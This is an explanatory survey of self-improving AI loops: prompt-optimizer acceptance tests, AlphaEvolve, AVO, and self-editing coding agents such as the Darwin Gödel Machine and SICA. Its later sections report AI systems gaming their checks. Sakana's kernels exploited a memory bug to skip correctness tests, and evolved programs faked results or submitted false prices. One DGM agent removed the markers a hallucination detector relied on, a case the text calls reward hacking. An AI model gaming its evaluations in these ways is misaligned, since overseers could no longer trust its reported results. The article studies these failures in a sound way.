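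Tests of other prompt optimizers also found that selection scores overstated gains, by varying amounts. In one set of runs in *SPLICE* (2026), a search gained 5.9 points on its selection set but only 0.1 on the test set. Across 17 edited prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the average gain was 7.9 points on the selection set and 5.2 on test tasks, so about two thirds of the gain was real. Even very noisy scores carry some information. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the median correlation between candidates' search scores and held-out scores was only 0.20, yet the chosen prompt typically beat the average candidate by 1.7 points on new tasks.

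### Acceptance rules that demand more evidence

The loops described so far use greedy acceptance, which takes the best candidate if it beats the incumbent by any margin. Hu and Tang compared this with three stricter rules.

The McNemar test uses only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. If the two versions are equally good, each such task is like a coin toss, and a win is a task that only the candidate passes. The rule accepts the candidate if coin tosses would produce at least as many wins less than 5 percent of the time. With 16 tasks, the smallest measured gain that can pass is 31 points, from five wins and no losses.

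Select-then-confirm splits the selection set in two. It picks the candidate that scores best on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half.

The Bayes threshold uses a pilot run to estimate how good proposals usually are. It accepts a candidate only if the expected true gain, given the pilot and the new scores, is above zero. If μ is the average true gain of a proposal and the candidates' errors are independent, the measured gain must exceed −μ · e²/s². In the TREC pilot for the 1.5B model, μ was −9.4 points after the first round and s was 7.1 points. With u at 0.1, as in the earlier example, a candidate would need a measured gain of about 12 points on 16 tasks, or 0.7 points on 256.

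The next table combines the four settings of the main study, with eight runs of each.

| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted in 32 runs, 16 tasks | Average real gain, 16 tasks | Average real gain, 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Bayes threshold | 50 | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| McNemar test | 3 | 2.0 | 7.7 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 tasks, the Bayes threshold and select-then-confirm ended about 2 points behind it, which could be due to chance. The study could reliably detect an average advantage of about 3 points for the Bayes threshold, so it may have missed a smaller one. The McNemar test missed most of the available gain on TREC because it rejected the large early improvements along with the noise.

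The Bayes threshold did work better when the researchers tested single decisions on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by about half a point, and the Bayes threshold did 0.8 points better, mainly because it accepted fewer changes. It accepted a change in 8 percent of decisions, compared with 44 percent for greedy acceptance. In a complete run, the loop reuses its tasks, which may already make greedy acceptance more cautious.

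### How reuse can lock in a lucky incumbent

Suppose an incumbent typically passes 10 out of 16 tasks but passes 12 of the 16 in the selection set. A better candidate that passes 11, both typically and on this set, will lose. The incumbent keeps its inflated score, which puts every later candidate at a disadvantage unless that candidate benefits from the same luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It can protect a loop from harmful changes, but it can also block real improvements.

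Two results fit the explanation that a candidate must make up for the incumbent's luck before its own luck can inflate its measured gain. With 16 tasks, the incumbent's excess score grew from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten. Changes accepted after the first one overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by the model for fresh tasks.

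The number of real improvements that lock-in blocks is less clear. In exploratory runs with 256 selection tasks, 16 percent of late candidates had higher held-out accuracy than the incumbent, but fewer than 2 percent had a higher selection score. Most of those held-out gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

Drawing new selection tasks every round would prevent lock-in. When Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 tasks, the loop accepted twice as many changes but gained only 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 with fixed tasks. Each method had only three runs, and the runs with new tasks also produced fewer usable candidates per round. Still, the result is consistent with lock-in doing more good than harm when most proposals are bad.

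Another option is to keep the same tasks but measure the incumbent again after accepting it, as *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) does. This removes luck that varies from run to run, such as a fortunate sample of the model's output. It does not remove the advantage the incumbent gets if the tasks happen to suit it, because that advantage recurs in every run.

### What PACE, REUSE and SIREN correct

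*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats acceptance as a series of bets. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the candidate on each task where the candidate and incumbent get different results. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate once the wealth reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The loop can therefore check after every task and stop early without raising that limit.

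Shawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models, with 40 tasks for selection and 120 separate tasks for checking. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it brought a very large gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of them did not improve accuracy on the separate tasks. PACE made only the useful change. With the 1.5B model, both methods gained 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE.

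In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run. At least 72 percent of them were useless or harmful, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same.

These results are compatible with Hu and Tang's. In both studies, strict tests reject most useless changes, but whether the final prompt is better depends on how large the available gains are. A gain of 57 points passes almost any test. When Shawn used a milder harmful instruction, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18. With only 16 tasks, PACE can rarely accept a change, because it needs at least eight more wins than losses. Hu and Tang tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions. In their exploratory full runs, a related betting test accepted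 no changes with 16 tasks.

PACE's guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time, and that candidate must be chosen without looking at the selection tasks. Picking the best of four first, or writing candidates in response to earlier scores on the same tasks, breaks that condition. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a method whose guarantee covers the whole run. The proposer learns only whether the loop accepted a change, not the scores. REUSE divides a total error allowance, such as 5 percent, among all the comparisons that any sequence of acceptances and rejections could lead to.

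Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a search for better machine-learning programs, with 2,000 selection examples and 30 runs of 200 rounds. Greedy acceptance made 75 changes that did not help, about a fifth of its total. A rule modelled on PACE made 4, and REUSE made none. But greedy acceptance and REUSE improved accuracy by almost the same amount, 7.04 and 7.02 points. The benefit of REUSE was a shorter and more trustworthy list of changes, which matters if someone has to review or maintain them. However, REUSE needs far more data than most prompt loops use. With four candidates and half of a 5 percent allowance used for the acceptance test, even the first change would need at least ten wins and no losses.

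SIREN, described in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), corrects the score reported after a prompt search without changing the search. It splits the evaluation tasks in two, uses one half to choose a prompt from the final shortlist and the other half to score it, and averages the results over ten random splits. It also estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the tasks. On mathematics and law questions, the winner's score as usually reported was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, while SIREN's score was within 0.2 points of it.

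That comparison favours SIREN because the reference value is based on SIREN's own selection rule, which gives some weight to every prompt that scores nearly as well as the best. Someone who deploys only the winner needs to know how well that prompt performs by itself. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the usual method and 0.24 for SIREN. The shortlists in these tests came from a separate pool of training tasks, so the usual method had less accumulated luck to correct than in a loop that reuses 16 tasks for 20 rounds.

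### Auditing with 64 separate tasks

A simpler correction is to set some tasks aside and never use them for selection. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent near the end of the run on 64 such tasks. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection tasks uses to score its candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 selection tasks, the gains the loops reported were on average 10.8 points too high. Measuring the gains on the held-out tasks reduced this average bias to zero.

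Individual audits were still off by about 6 points, compared with 15.5 for the loops' own reports. The average real gain in these runs was also about 6 points, so one audit often cannot show whether a loop has improved anything. The standard-error formula gives an error of this size for 64 tasks when the variance of the difference is 0.2. Doubling the audit to 128 tasks reduced the error to 4.4 points, and detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred. The audit also stays unbiased only if nobody uses it to select a result. An operator who runs ten loops and keeps the one with the best audit score is using the audit tasks as another selection set.

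The study covers only changes to instructions, on tasks with short answers that a fixed rule can mark, and includes no agent or code tasks. Agents often get different results when they repeat a task, and Hu and Tang's formula predicts that this extra noise will increase the overstatement if the spread of the candidates' true gains stays the same. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a search using 24 selection tasks produced a real improvement, raising the score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about other topics, though the gain on the selection set was larger. Results were less stable for agents that keep written notes from earlier tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), shuffling the order of the tasks turned an expected improvement of 1.5 percent into a loss of 4.5 percent.

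## AlphaEvolve: changing programs that a machine can score

AlphaEvolve is an improvement loop for computer programs. Language models propose edits, an automatic test scores each edited program, and an archive supplies earlier programs as starting points for further edits. Google DeepMind introduced it in May 2025 (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Its predecessor, FunSearch (2023), evolved single Python functions of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of model samples. AlphaEvolve edits up to hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples.

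The user must supply a function that scores any candidate without human help. This rules out tasks that need manual experiments, but it suits much of mathematics and software engineering.

### One program through a full cycle

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains an image classifier.

1. The user marks the code that may change by placing a comment before and after each block. Here the marked code includes the network and its optimizer. The scoring function stays outside the blocks, so the model cannot edit it.
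2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent from the archive, along with other programs to serve as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2 percent of images correctly and an earlier program 79.6 percent. The prompt can also include research papers, the evaluator's output and instructions that a model has written, which evolve in a separate archive.
3. A model replies with a diff, a list of changes that each quote a piece of the existing code and give its replacement. In the example, the model judges the network too small and replaces its three main blocks with six. It also switches to an optimizer that penalizes large weights.
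4. AlphaEvolve applies the diff to the parent and runs the child through an evaluation cascade, a series of tests of increasing difficulty. The first is small and catches faulty programs. Only children that do well enough go on to the next.
5. The child enters the archive with its scores, and later prompts can use it as a parent or as inspiration.

Many of these cycles run at the same time. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies a large number of edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.

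The cascade matters because a single full test may take around 100 hours of computing. Suppose a full test takes 100 minutes, a first test takes 5, and a fifth of candidates pass the first test. The average candidate then takes 25 minutes, so four times as many can be tested in the same computing time. But the first test may reject a program whose advantage would appear only in the full test.

### Islands and grids

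An archive that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill with near-copies of one program. Novikov and colleagues say that two older methods for avoiding this problem inspired AlphaEvolve's archive, but they don't give the archive's exact rules.

The first divides the archive into islands, populations that evolve mostly apart and occasionally exchange members. If one island settles on a poor approach, the others can continue with different ones. The second, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by features other than the score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. The grid can then keep a short program that scores 70 and a long one that scores 90, while discarding a second long program that scores 85. GEPA's Pareto frontier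 also preserves variety, but by comparing scores on individual tasks.

### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 by 2 matrices that uses 7 instead of 8, and applying it recursively reduces the 4 by 4 case to 49.

AlphaEvolve searched for better methods indirectly, by evolving a program that looks for them. It started from a standard gradient-based search. The selection score combined the fewest multiplications the program reached on each of several matrix sizes with the share of random starts that reached that minimum. Over 15 successive edits, AlphaEvolve added random noise to help the program explore and a penalty that pulled its numbers towards whole and half values. The evaluator rounds a method's numbers to such values before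 checking it, so the methods it accepts are exact.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, including real ones, with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement in this setting in 56 years on Strassen's method, which uses 49. The setting excludes some earlier methods that also used fewer than 49. Most of these can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, and one with 47, found by an earlier AI system, works only in arithmetic with two elements, 0 and 1.

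AlphaEvolve improved the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes in all. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. Such results need no held-out score, because anyone can multiply out the 48 products and confirm that the method is correct.

### Results on Google's own systems

A rule for scheduling jobs does need a held-out score, since it has to work on future jobs. Google's data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory while its processors still have room, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve searched for a function that ranks the machines available for each job, using a simulator and records of past workloads. If c is the job's share of a machine's free processor capacity and m its share of the free memory, the function it found is

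score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. A job that would take 20 percent of each resource gives a machine a score of −2.4, while one that would take 10 percent of the processors and 40 percent of the memory gives −4.75. The scheduler picks the machine with the highest score, so it tends to avoid using up one resource while leaving some of the other unusable. The function beat the existing rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google deployed it, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

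AlphaEvolve also optimized a kernel, a small program for an AI chip, used to multiply matrices when training Gemini. It searched for a better rule for dividing large matrices into tiles, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes to select the rule and the other half to test it. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the loop helped to train the kind of model that proposes its edits, though a 1 percent saving in training time does little to improve those proposals.

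AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's TPU chips, a change that later design tools found independently. In addition, it edited the compiled code for one GPU version of FlashAttention, a standard implementation of the attention operation in language models, and made it 32 percent faster. Each edit was tested on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

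Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was using the system regularly in TPU design. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken months. It also cut by 20 percent the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. In July, Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers, as Tom Beyer announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026).

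These deployments show that the new code was useful, but not that finding it required evolutionary search, because Google compares the results with earlier systems, not with simpler searches. People also contributed a great deal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### What the ablations show

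Novikov and colleagues tested what each part contributes on the matrix problem by removing the archive, the background information in the prompt and the evolving instructions, one at a time. In other runs, they allowed edits only to the program's loss function or used only a small model. Each change worsened the result at the same computing budget. Removing the archive or the background information also worsened the result on a second problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The results are averages over three runs.

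The run without an archive gave the model the same starting program every time, so it lost both the archive's variety and the chance to build on earlier successes. The comparison therefore supports building on earlier programs, but it doesn't show whether an archive works better than keeping only the best program so far.

### AVO: an agent in place of a single edit

AlphaEvolve's models write each edit in one go. They cannot run the code, read an error message and try again before submitting. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, give the whole job of producing a candidate to a coding agent. If P is the collection of earlier programs, the older design is

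new candidate = Generate(Sample(P)),

where a fixed rule does the sampling and a model does the generating. In AVO, short for Agentic Variation Operators, it becomes

new candidate = Agent(P, K, f),

where K is a library of documentation and existing code, and f is the scoring function. The agent decides which earlier versions to study, makes a change, tests it, looks for the cause of any failure and revises. It commits a version only if the output is correct and the speed at least matches the incumbent's. A supervising mechanism reviews the run and suggests new directions when progress stalls.

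The team at NVIDIA used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to optimize an attention kernel for the company's B200 GPU over seven days. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and committed 40 versions. For one version, it found that one group of threads was running out of registers, the fastest memory on the chip, while another group had unused ones. Moving eight registers per thread group made the kernel 2.1 percent faster in one mode and no faster in the other.

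When each word could attend only to earlier words, the final kernel was 0.4 to 3.5 percent faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library and 5.0 to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, whose source code was in the agent's library. Without that restriction, it was about level with both on shorter texts. The agent had optimized for these same settings, so Chen and colleagues also tested 80 combinations of batch size, text length and masking, at most eight of which the search had used. The improvement extended beyond the settings used in the search, as the kernel was faster than cuDNN in 68 of the 80 combinations and faster than FlashAttention-4 in 74, with average gains of 10.0 and 3.0 percent respectively.

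On three other kernel tasks, AVO's kernels ran about 31 percent faster than those from the best of three evolutionary systems given the same number of hours. The agent may have used more computation, since the systems were matched on hours and not on tokens. On one task, removing the supervising mechanism raised the running time of the kernel AVO found from 18.4 to 34.6 microseconds, while removing the library raised it only to 18.8.

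The main AVO experiment followed a single line of versions, so it used hardly any evolution in the usual sense. In a preliminary test, eight agents that shared their programs every four hours found kernels with 4.0 to 12.6 percent less delay than the best of eight agents working alone. Sharing may therefore help even an agent that can already test and revise its programs.

### Comparisons with repeated sampling

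If a model writes 1,000 programs independently, the best of them may be very good even though no program builds on another. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares this sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. It also tests a sequential version that shows the model three programs chosen at random from the previous round, regardless of score.

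Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the sequential version did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily change with more runs, but they provide no evidence that its more complicated search helped.

How people set up a problem made a larger difference. ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, and in one of three without them. On another problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote that problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

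Comparing search methods by the number of programs they generate can hide differences in how many tokens they use. Evolutionary prompts are long because they contain earlier programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) at IBM found that one evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. They compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks. With equal token budgets, evolution led by 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It led by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible.

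The change from proposals to tokens reduced evolution's average lead only from 9 to 7 percent, a smaller effect than the paper's title suggests. The effect was small because extra samples were by then adding little on most tasks. Evolution's lead on those tasks was already small once the researchers excluded programs that exploited the scorer.

Neither study separates the benefit of revising a program from the benefit of keeping an archive. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40 programming-contest problems. Each search had a budget of 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars. Refinement here means repeatedly revising one program after seeing its test results. Hidden test cases determined the final scores.

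| Search method | Average score | Programs tested per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement in separate short attempts | 1560 | 54 |
| FlashEvolve: short attempts, most starting from the best program so far | 1542 | 41 |
| Refinement in one long attempt | 1458 | 36 |
| AIDE: a tree of attempts that expands the best program | 1429 | 47 |
| Independent sampling | 1426 | 96 |
| ShinkaEvolve, as adapted by the researchers | 1402 | 27 |

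Short attempts at refinement scored 133 points higher than independent sampling and 158 higher than ShinkaEvolve. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, but the 18-point gap between the top two methods could be. Programs from the archive took up almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, which left fewer tokens for testing new ones. The token shortage was not the only problem, because with twice the tokens ShinkaEvolve tested more programs than FlashEvolve and still scored 108 points lower under a slightly more lenient scoring rule. The advantage of refinement over sampling was less certain on two other sets of problems, where FlashEvolve's lead could be due to chance in each case.

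Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, removed the archive. Their loop samples 64 or 512 edits of the current program from a model, replaces the program with the best edit if that edit scores at least as well, and repeats. With a small open model, it beat repeated sampling on circle packing and set a published record, though this differs from the previous record only in the ninth digit. On a problem about sets of numbers, the methods did equally well.

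### The case for evolution

In the studies above, building on a good program usually helps, but the evidence that a large archive helps is weak. Several findings still support evolution, or at least limit what we can conclude from these comparisons.

One concern is that the budgets may be too small. Oved and colleagues could compare the methods only up to the number of samples they had collected, which covered about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. Evolution was still improving at that point and sampling had nearly stopped, so they treat their margins as minimum estimates. The same group found in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) that rankings among evolutionary systems also depend on the budget. On one task, the system that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. Gideoni and colleagues expect their own conclusion to hold at larger budgets, citing later work in which a very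 simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

Testing candidates can also take more computing than generating tokens. If one test takes 100 hours of computing, a long prompt adds little to the total, and it makes sense to compare methods after equal numbers of candidates. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared methods this way on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method had 64 proposals and ten runs. Evolution kept finding better programs throughout, while prompting without feedback gained little after the first few proposals.

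How much editing helps also depends on the task. Oved and colleagues attribute the large gains on the Heilbronn problem to a long path of possible improvements, along which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. An operator could test whether a task is like this with little compute by sampling first and starting to edit once new samples stop helping, as Sakarvadia and colleagues did.

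### When the evaluator is wrong

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

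Outside users tested the published kernels within days. One found that Sakana's code ran three times slower than normal, according to a press report reprinted in Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle mistake in the original code. Sakana published a correction on 22 February, quoted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025). The company credited readers with discovering that the system had "found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

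A kernel can pass a faulty check of this kind without computing anything, for example by returning memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation. Such a kernel appears extremely fast. People found the exploit by running the kernels outside Sakana's evaluator.

An archive can make the damage worse, because a program that cheats gets a high score and becomes a parent of new programs. In the IBM experiments, one program for scheduling database transactions scored five times as high as the best independent sample by placing only 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick. Oved and colleagues reran the candidates and counted the transactions each one placed, which reduced that system's lead from 406 percent to 2 percent.

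Rerunning a program does not help if the second test relies on the same false information. On another task, programs had to plan cheap routes for sending data between cloud regions, and the simulator calculated the cost from prices that each program submitted. Some programs submitted prices far below the real ones. Their plans delivered all the data, so they also passed the added check, and the researchers found the false prices only by comparing the submitted network with the original.

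## The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines: coding agents that edit their own code

AlphaEvolve and AVO improve other programs, while the model or agent that writes the edits stays the same. But a coding agent is itself a program, so it can also edit its own code. If an edit makes the agent a better programmer, its next edit may be better too. These edits change the agent's harness but not the model's weights.

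In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues built such a loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests on coding tasks, and keeps an archive of agents that evolve from one another. The researchers assume that an agent with a higher score on coding tasks is also better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a coding task too.

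The tasks came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains problems that users reported in Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the agent has fixed them. Polyglot has 225 programming exercises in six languages.

### How one agent produces the next

The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing, creating or overwriting whole files. Each iteration worked as follows.

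1. DGM picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a feature request.
3. The parent receives the request and edits its own repository, which produces a child.
4. DGM tests the child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

In step 2, o1 also received the hidden tests for the failed task, so a request could have carried answers into the agent's code. Its instructions were to avoid changes specific to one problem or project. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and edits and found no sign of memorized solutions.

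Step 4 works in stages, like AlphaEvolve's evaluation cascade. On SWE-bench, a child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. It attempts another 140 only if it solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing 80 agents on all 200 would have cost about $93,000. The whole run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

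The agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents or the tests themselves, though later systems open parts of that procedure to change.

### Why weaker agents stay in the archive

DGM favours parents that score well and have few children. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code, then

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n).

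An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all agents' weights. The first factor in the weight rises steeply around a score of 50 percent, and the second falls as the agent produces more working children. The invented archive below has three agents.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
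| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but DGM has already built on it four times, so it is more likely to choose B next. It could still choose C.

A low-scoring agent can contain a change that helps only after further edits. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, and a loop that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. The lower scores may have been partly noise. On 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two agents is about 6 percentage points if they get different results on a fifth of the tasks. The archive therefore also keeps good agents that scored low by chance.

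### Gains and ablations

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent. The best openly available agent at the time, which was human-designed, solved 51.0 percent of the same tasks. DGM had used these tasks to choose among its agents, so 50.0 percent is not a held-out score. Luck in selection may have added several points, but it could not explain a 30-point gain.

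On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used for selection, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. If the agents scored the same on those 50 tasks in the full-benchmark run, their gain on the other 175 was about 14 points. The gain on the selection tasks then overstated the gain on the rest by about 10 points.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions. The table gives the best scores in percent, on the tasks used during the search.

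| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the first agent wrote every edit, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 points in the full version. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on agents becoming better at editing themselves. The other 11 points are evidence that self-improvement helped, and so is the higher share of new agents that could still edit code. That share was 51 percent in the full version and 33 percent with the first agent writing every edit.

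Three runs of the full version on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps of 8 and 10 points there are probably not due to chance. But on SWE-bench, the version without self-improvement and the version without an archive each cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full run, and might have improved further with an equal budget.

### What the successful edits changed

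The path to the best SWE-bench agent consisted mostly of ordinary engineering:

- The agent retried when its solution was empty or changed only test files.
- The file tool could show a range of lines, and later replace one exact piece of text without rewriting the whole file.
- When a conversation became too long for the model, the agent summarized the older part and continued.
- The agent wrote up to three solutions, ran the project's existing tests on each and kept the best. A model broke ties.
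- Each new attempt could draw on the earlier solutions and their test results.

The last two changes use more computation on each task. Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents cost more to run, but they don't compare the final agent with the first agent when it is given three attempts. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation.

Several of the improvements also worked with other models. The best SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 59.5 percent of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0 percent for the first agent. With o3-mini it solved 33.0 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. It also solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the first agent.

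The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0 to 24.5 percent, which could be due to chance. With two Claude models in place of o3-mini, it beat the first agent's Polyglot score by just over one point. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalize, but a difference of about three tasks in 225 is too small to support that.

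### A perfect score without a repair

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether DGM could fix a fault in the agent. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. One such output was a fake test run in which every test passed.

The harness recorded markers whenever the agent really used a tool. A detector looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating tool use. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2.0. One agent reached 1.67 with real improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another reached 2.0 after only two edits by removing the markers, although the instructions said not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find even if the model still invented results.

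This is reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues found it by examining the edit, since it could not be detected from the perfect score. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see that code.

### SICA: always building on the best version

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, is a simpler loop that Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. It also keeps an archive, and the agent can read the earlier results there, but the best agent so far always writes the next version. "Best" refers to a utility that combines accuracy, cost and time:

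U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time / 300 s)).

SICA halves U if the agent reaches the 300-second limit. An agent that solves a task for $2 in 120 seconds gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. One that solves it for $9.50 in 290 seconds gets 0.52. An agent that gave up immediately at almost no cost would get nearly 0.50, so with these weights a slow, expensive success scores only slightly higher than an immediate failure.

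SICA's accuracy on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose unevenly from 17 to 53 percent over 15 iterations. It was 38 percent after four iterations, 27 after eight, 47 after nine and 27 again after thirteen, then 53 and 51 in the last two. With 50 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so the exact peak means little, but the overall rise is too large to be noise. Like DGM, SICA developed tools for editing parts of files. It also wrote one for finding where a name is defined in a codebase. The run cost about $7,000.

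The same method helped little on hard mathematics and science questions. The agent mostly passed these to o3-mini, which already scored 87 and 79 percent on the two sets alone. The first version of the whole agent averaged only 76 percent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that extra prompts meant to encourage reasoning can interrupt a model that already reasons well.

### The case for judging an agent by its descendants

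DGM and SICA both treat a high score as a sign that an agent is worth building on. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) objects that the ability to solve tasks now is different from the ability to produce good successors. An agent might score well because of a narrow trick that leaves its code hard to extend, while a lower-scoring agent might have cleaner code that is easier to improve.

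Their alternative uses clades, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote about clades, which gave the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) its name. An agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, is the expected true score of the agent that the search would finally select from its clade. Nobody can know this in advance, so HGM estimates it from past tests:

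estimated CMP = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade.

In the invented family tree below, every agent has attempted 10 tasks.

| Parent | Parent's own passes | First child's passes | Second child's passes | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15/30 = 50% |
| B | 4 | 7 | 7 | 18/30 = 60% |

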